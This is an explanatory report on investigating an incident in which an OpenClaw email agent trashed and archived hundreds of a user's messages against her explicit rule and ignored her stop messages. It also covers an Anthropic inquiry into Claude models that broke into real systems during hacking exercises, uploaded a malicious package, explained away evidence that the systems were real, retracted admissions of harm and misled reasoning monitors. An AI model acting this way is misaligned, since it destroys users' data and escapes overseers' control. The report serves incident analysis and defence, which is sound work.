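| The agent's claim | Where to look | What this could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It remembers the rule | Session log, including the stored compaction summary | Whether the model had the rule at the first deletion and at the reply | Whether the model made any use of it |
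| It trashed and archived hundreds of emails | Command history in the log; the mailbox | Which commands ran and which messages moved | From the mailbox alone, who moved them |
| This broke her rule | Yue's messages in the log | Her exact words, and whether she approved anything | How to divide the blame |
| It wrote a new rule into memory | MEMORY.md, its time of last change, and the edit command in the log | Whether the rule is there, and whether the edit came before the reply | Whether the model will obey it |
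| It won't happen again | Repeated test runs | A failure rate under test conditions | The rate in real use |

### How good the records are

Yue could quickly test her explanation that compaction caused the deletions by checking one small file, the session store. According to OpenClaw's documentation from January 2026, it records the number of completed compactions and the time of the last memory flush. If the count for her chat was zero, compaction did not cause the deletions. A higher count would not prove that it did, because the count doesn't show when the compactions happened, so she would still have to check the session log.

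The store is also easy to change. OpenClaw describes it as safe to edit, whereas the program only ever adds to the end of the log. Yue's agent could run commands on the computer that held both files, so in principle it could have altered either. There is no sign that it did, but a copy made before anyone questioned the agent would be better evidence than the originals a week later. (OpenClaw has since moved session state into a database, according to OpenClaw's current documentation, so an investigator would now look there.)

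A log can differ from what the user saw and from what the model received. According to OpenClaw's documentation from the time of the incident, an extension can insert messages that the model receives but the chat window hides. Such a message would appear in the log but not in Yue's screenshots, so the log is one place to look for the leftover instruction to be proactive that she never found. OpenClaw can also trim old command results from what it sends to the model without changing the log. Trimming should not have removed Yue's instruction, because it was a message and not a command result. But if the agent had read the rule from a file on disk, the log could still show that text after OpenClaw had stopped sending it to the model.

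The mailbox is more independent, because the mail provider keeps it on its own computers. Listing the messages in the trash would replace "hundreds" with a number, as long as someone did it within the 30 days before Gmail deletes them. Archived messages are harder to count, since they are mixed in with everything Yue had archived herself. The paper *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends combining logs from whoever runs the agent with logs from the company providing the tool. It argues that the first are better for understanding the agent's behaviour, while the second may show more about the tool's effects.

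Even the provider's records may not identify the agent. If it signed in with Yue's own credentials, its deletions could look the same as hers. For this reason, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes that reports of security incidents involving agents list the tokens an agent used to sign in, as well as the tools it actually used. Yue could set up a separate token for the agent in a few minutes.

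### What investigators ask for

Records show what happened, but someone still has to work out why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including the code around the model. OpenClaw's compaction would belong here.
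- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task and its surroundings, such as an inbox far bigger than the one Yue had used for testing.
- **Cognitive errors** are faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. If the rule was in the context and the agent passed over it, that was an error of observation. The label describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

Each group of causes calls for a different repair. To tell the causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the code around it, the exact versions of both, settings such as the random seed, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. Almost none of this is public in Yue's case. Ezell and colleagues found the same gap in a case that experts had examined closely, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email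 extract confidential data. Public advisories explained what happened but left out the logs that would show how the hidden instructions got past the model.

Sharing a log detailed enough to explain the deletions would be a privacy risk, because it would contain much of Yue's mail. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists stored transcripts among the program's privacy risks, since they can keep sensitive information long after the conversation it was needed for. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing redacted logs and letting investigators request the rest. They also recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an inquiry starts. Yue was in an unusually good position to limit what she disclosed, because the log was on her own computer and she could have published only the compaction entry and the commands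 around it.

### An inquiry that had the logs

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which shows how much investigators can learn with complete records and access to the models. Four Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions for each exercise said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

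Anthropic's first report, in July, described three of the incidents, which the company had found by searching the records of about 141,000 test runs. The company judged them closer to operational failures than to misconduct, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. By September it regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

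The later inquiry still used the models' own explanations, but tested them. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Investigators showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. It was evidently able to recognise the evidence, but what it had already written and done affected its interpretation.

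Investigators also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. The answers varied with things that had nothing to do with the truth:

- Soon after it had decided to upload the package, about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible real effect. After the first compaction almost none did, and after the second the share rose again to about 30% or 40%.
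- Answers acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in one comparison, and 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.
- When the model admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. It stopped or did less in only 7%.

A general question such as "What's going on?" also often got a different answer than a pointed one did. Yue's first message to her agent that evening happened to begin with the same words.

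Even so, Anthropic writes that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That seems a weak reason after such results, though the alternatives have problems too. Tools that translate a model's internal activations into words can produce made-up details, and Anthropic treats their results as only suggestive.

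In one case, investigators told an internal research model that it had been explaining away evidence, and asked whether this was biased. In every answer, the model at least partly conceded that it was. The question was leading, so these answers alone would prove little. The admission is believable because fresh copies of the model had judged 66% of the same evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

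Anthropic was investigating its own product and used language models to classify most of the answers. It has given METR access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation.

### Running it again

The inquiry's most useful method was to restore the model to a saved point and let it continue many times. A single transcript shows only what the model did once, and another run from the same point may go differently.

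The internal research model, for example, broke into several outside systems, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When investigators restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so its restraint may have been mostly luck rather than good judgement.

Investigators can also test a stated reason by re-running the episode with one thing changed and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, they added evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. Its statements about the simulation therefore can't fully explain what it did. It gave up that route only when they added a line stating outright that the computer was on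 the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

Someone with Yue's log could do something similar:

1. Restore the agent's context as it was just before the first command that trashed an email, with the same model and the same version of OpenClaw.
2. Connect it to a copy of the mailbox, so that no real mail is at risk.
3. Let it continue 100 times, then another 100 times with her rule added after the summary.
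4. Compare how many runs in each set delete anything.

A large drop in deletions in the second set would support Yue's explanation that the missing rule mattered. If the agent deleted mail just as often with the rule in place, something else was causing the deletions, and the next step would be to remove other instructions one at a time.

The same method could put a number on the promise. With the new rule in MEMORY.md, suppose the agent completes n independent test sessions without a single unapproved deletion. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

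(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

for all but small n. Twenty clean sessions rule out only rates above about 14%, while 100 rule out rates above about 3%.

This gets expensive, because 200 runs with 180,000 tokens of context each require reading at least 36 million tokens before the agent has done anything. For comparison, Wang and colleagues spent about $800 testing GPT-5.4-mini with long conversations. Restored runs can also give misleading results, because an agent whose context is already full of deletions may keep deleting, and a copy of a mailbox never behaves exactly like the original. The method can't be used once a company withdraws the model.

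OpenClaw has made the first step easier. Its release notes from July 2026 list a view of earlier checkpoints and a command for forking a transcript, which creates a second conversation from an existing one. A user who forks a session to test an agent should first disconnect the agent from the real mailbox.

### How to question an agent

Asking the agent takes much less work, and its answer can still help an investigator decide where to look. But each question adds to the conversation, and a long enough exchange can set off another compaction, so it is best to copy the log and the memory files and cut off the agent's access to the mail before asking anything. A neutral request would then be something like "List every command in this session that changed a message, with its time and result, and quote the log." This wording does not supply the rule or suggest that the agent broke one, and a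 wrong answer is easy to catch.

The investigator can then give the log to several fresh sessions, or to another model, and ask the same question. Where the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, since copies of one model can share a mistake. The investigator should therefore check the important lines by hand. Even an answer about motive, such as "I was finishing the archiving job", would suggest which line of the summary to read and which instruction to remove in a re-run.

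Some people think that pressing an agent to confess does harm. Goedecke wrote *Do not yell at the language model* in response to the Replit case, in which Lemkin even asked the agent for an apology letter to the company's support staff. He argues that a model stays in the character the conversation has given it, so if that character is an incompetent assistant who keeps making mistakes, more mistakes become more likely. He advises correcting the error briefly and moving on, starting a new conversation or, where the tool allows it, going back to the message before the mistake and rewriting it.

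He offers no experiment, but Anthropic's re-runs give the general idea some support. When investigators reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task just before its next action, it stopped in 90% of runs. When three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%. A model's earlier conduct does seem to make it more likely to continue in the same way. But the test used reminders in the middle of an attack, and it doesn't show that apologising makes things worse.

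Goedecke's advice to rewind the conversation suits someone who wants to get back to work. Yue could have followed it without losing anything if she had saved the log first, but rewinding without a copy would have made it harder to find out what happened to her mail.

### Keeping the rule in view

None of this prevents another deletion. The easiest way to prevent one is to make sure the model still has the user's rule after compaction, for instance with the separate list of rules that Wang and colleagues propose. The averages below cover the compaction methods they tested with the list.

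| Setting | Rules kept in the summary | Rules kept in the list | Obedient choice, summary only | Obedient choice, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using tools | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Online research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Ordinary chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Building the list for a 100,000-token conversation took 0.03 seconds when the user had written one message, and at most about 13 seconds when the user had written hundreds. It requires no training and no change to the main model.

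The compliance figures are less reassuring than they look, because guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. The model also answered right after receiving the list, while a working agent might run dozens of commands before the one that matters. The reminder's effect on Mythos 5 had weakened after three turns.

OpenClaw has improved its summaries since February, as the section on compaction described. According to its September 2026 documentation, the model writing the summary now also receives the recent messages that will stay in the conversation, so it can take account of what the user has just said. A user can also start a compaction by hand and specify what it should focus on. These features help the model keep the rule, but they don't block an action that breaks it.

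### A stop command outside the model

Yue could not stop her agent by text because the program did not recognise her messages as commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the record of a code change, includes the six stop words the program accepted before the change: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. A message had to consist of one of these words, regardless of capitals or surrounding spaces, or be the command "/stop". Anything else, including "STOP OPENCLAW", went to the model as ordinary conversation.

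The developers changed this within a day or two of her posts. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list new stop phrases, support for several more languages and tolerance for punctuation at the end. The new phrases include "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything" and "do not do that", which match the three orders Yue sent almost word for word. The notes do not mention her, but a coincidence seems very unlikely. With the new version, her message at 6:01 would have ended the run, and she would not have needed to go to the Mac mini.

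This is a real safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model complying. The program recognises the phrase, ends the run, clears waiting messages for that session and stops any helper agents the run had started. But the user's message must still match a listed phrase exactly. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the February list, and a frightened user could easily type it. Looser matching would catch more emergencies but would also cut off ordinary requests that contain the word "stop". The safeguard also requires somebody to watch the agent, which defeats much of the purpose of an agent that works alone for hours.

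### Approval gates

An approval gate blocks an action until the user consents, so it doesn't depend on her noticing a problem. OpenClaw already had one. Its *Exec approvals* (2026), dated 21 February, two days before Yue's posts, compares the gate to a safety interlock and describes the user's approval as optional. Yue's settings are unknown, but her agent ran one command after another while she objected, so those commands evidently didn't require her approval.

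Users probably leave approvals off because they are off by default. In April 2026 OpenClaw's documentation called the default for commands on the user's own computer "YOLO" ("you only live once") and told users to tighten it if they wanted approvals. By June, OpenClaw documented three settings for when the program asks for approval: never, only for commands that aren't on an approved list, or for every command. If the program needs approval and can't reach anyone, it blocks the command unless the user has chosen otherwise.

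Asking the user to approve every action is safe but tiring. An agent that opened the 460 messages in the inbox experiment one by one would ask 460 times before it had suggested anything, and a user who clicks "yes" that often will stop reading the requests. An approved list reduces the number of requests, but it has to separate safe actions from risky ones. The example in OpenClaw's documentation approves a program by its location on disk. Yue's agent searched her mail with a command-line program called gog, and if it used the same program to trash messages, approving gog would have allowed both searching and trashing.

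A single approval can also cover too much. One comment in Willison's transcription reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that loop was one command, one "yes" would have approved the whole loop. A good approval step for email would show which messages the command will affect and limit their number.

Gates are software and can fail without warning. The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) of 15 April lists a bug report about checks meant to run before each tool call. They loaded without an error and showed as "Ready", but never ran. The newsletter also mentions a fix for an approval window whose layout broke when a command was very long, which is the sort of command a user most needs to read. Yue could test a gate by telling the agent to trash one worthless email and checking whether an approval request appears first.

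Companies increasingly use another model to approve an agent's actions, which saves the user's time. Anthropic tested its automatic checks on the three incidents in the July report. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions without asking a person, would have blocked two of them. Separate monitors, which review the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted its reasoning that nothing was real. An approval check should judge the command rather than the agent's explanation of it.

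### Permissions and recoverable deletion

The agent did not need the power to delete email. Yue wanted suggestions, and Google lets a program connect to Gmail with permission to read messages but not change them. If she had granted only that permission, Gmail would have blocked any attempt to trash her messages, even if the agent had lost her rule and misread its summary.

With read-only access, Yue would have to do the archiving and deleting herself, or give the agent temporary permission to do it after approving its list. The agent could also still leak what it reads. And the limit holds only if the agent has no other way into the account. Jin and colleagues warn about browsers that are already signed in to the user's accounts, and an agent with free use of the Mac mini might find one. Mythos 5 got onto the internet with credentials it found during its exercise.

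Anthropic's incidents also show the risk of stating a limit without enforcing it. The models' instructions said there was no internet access, but nobody had made sure this was true. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been properly cut off from the internet.

Users who want an agent to clear their inbox can at least make its mistakes reversible. Gmail has an intermediate permission that lets a program move messages to the trash but not erase them permanently, though users can recover those messages only if they look in time. Having the agent apply a label such as "proposed for deletion" is safer, because users can see exactly which messages it chose, and the messages stay until users remove them. But the labeled messages still clutter the inbox, and neither method makes mistakes less likely.
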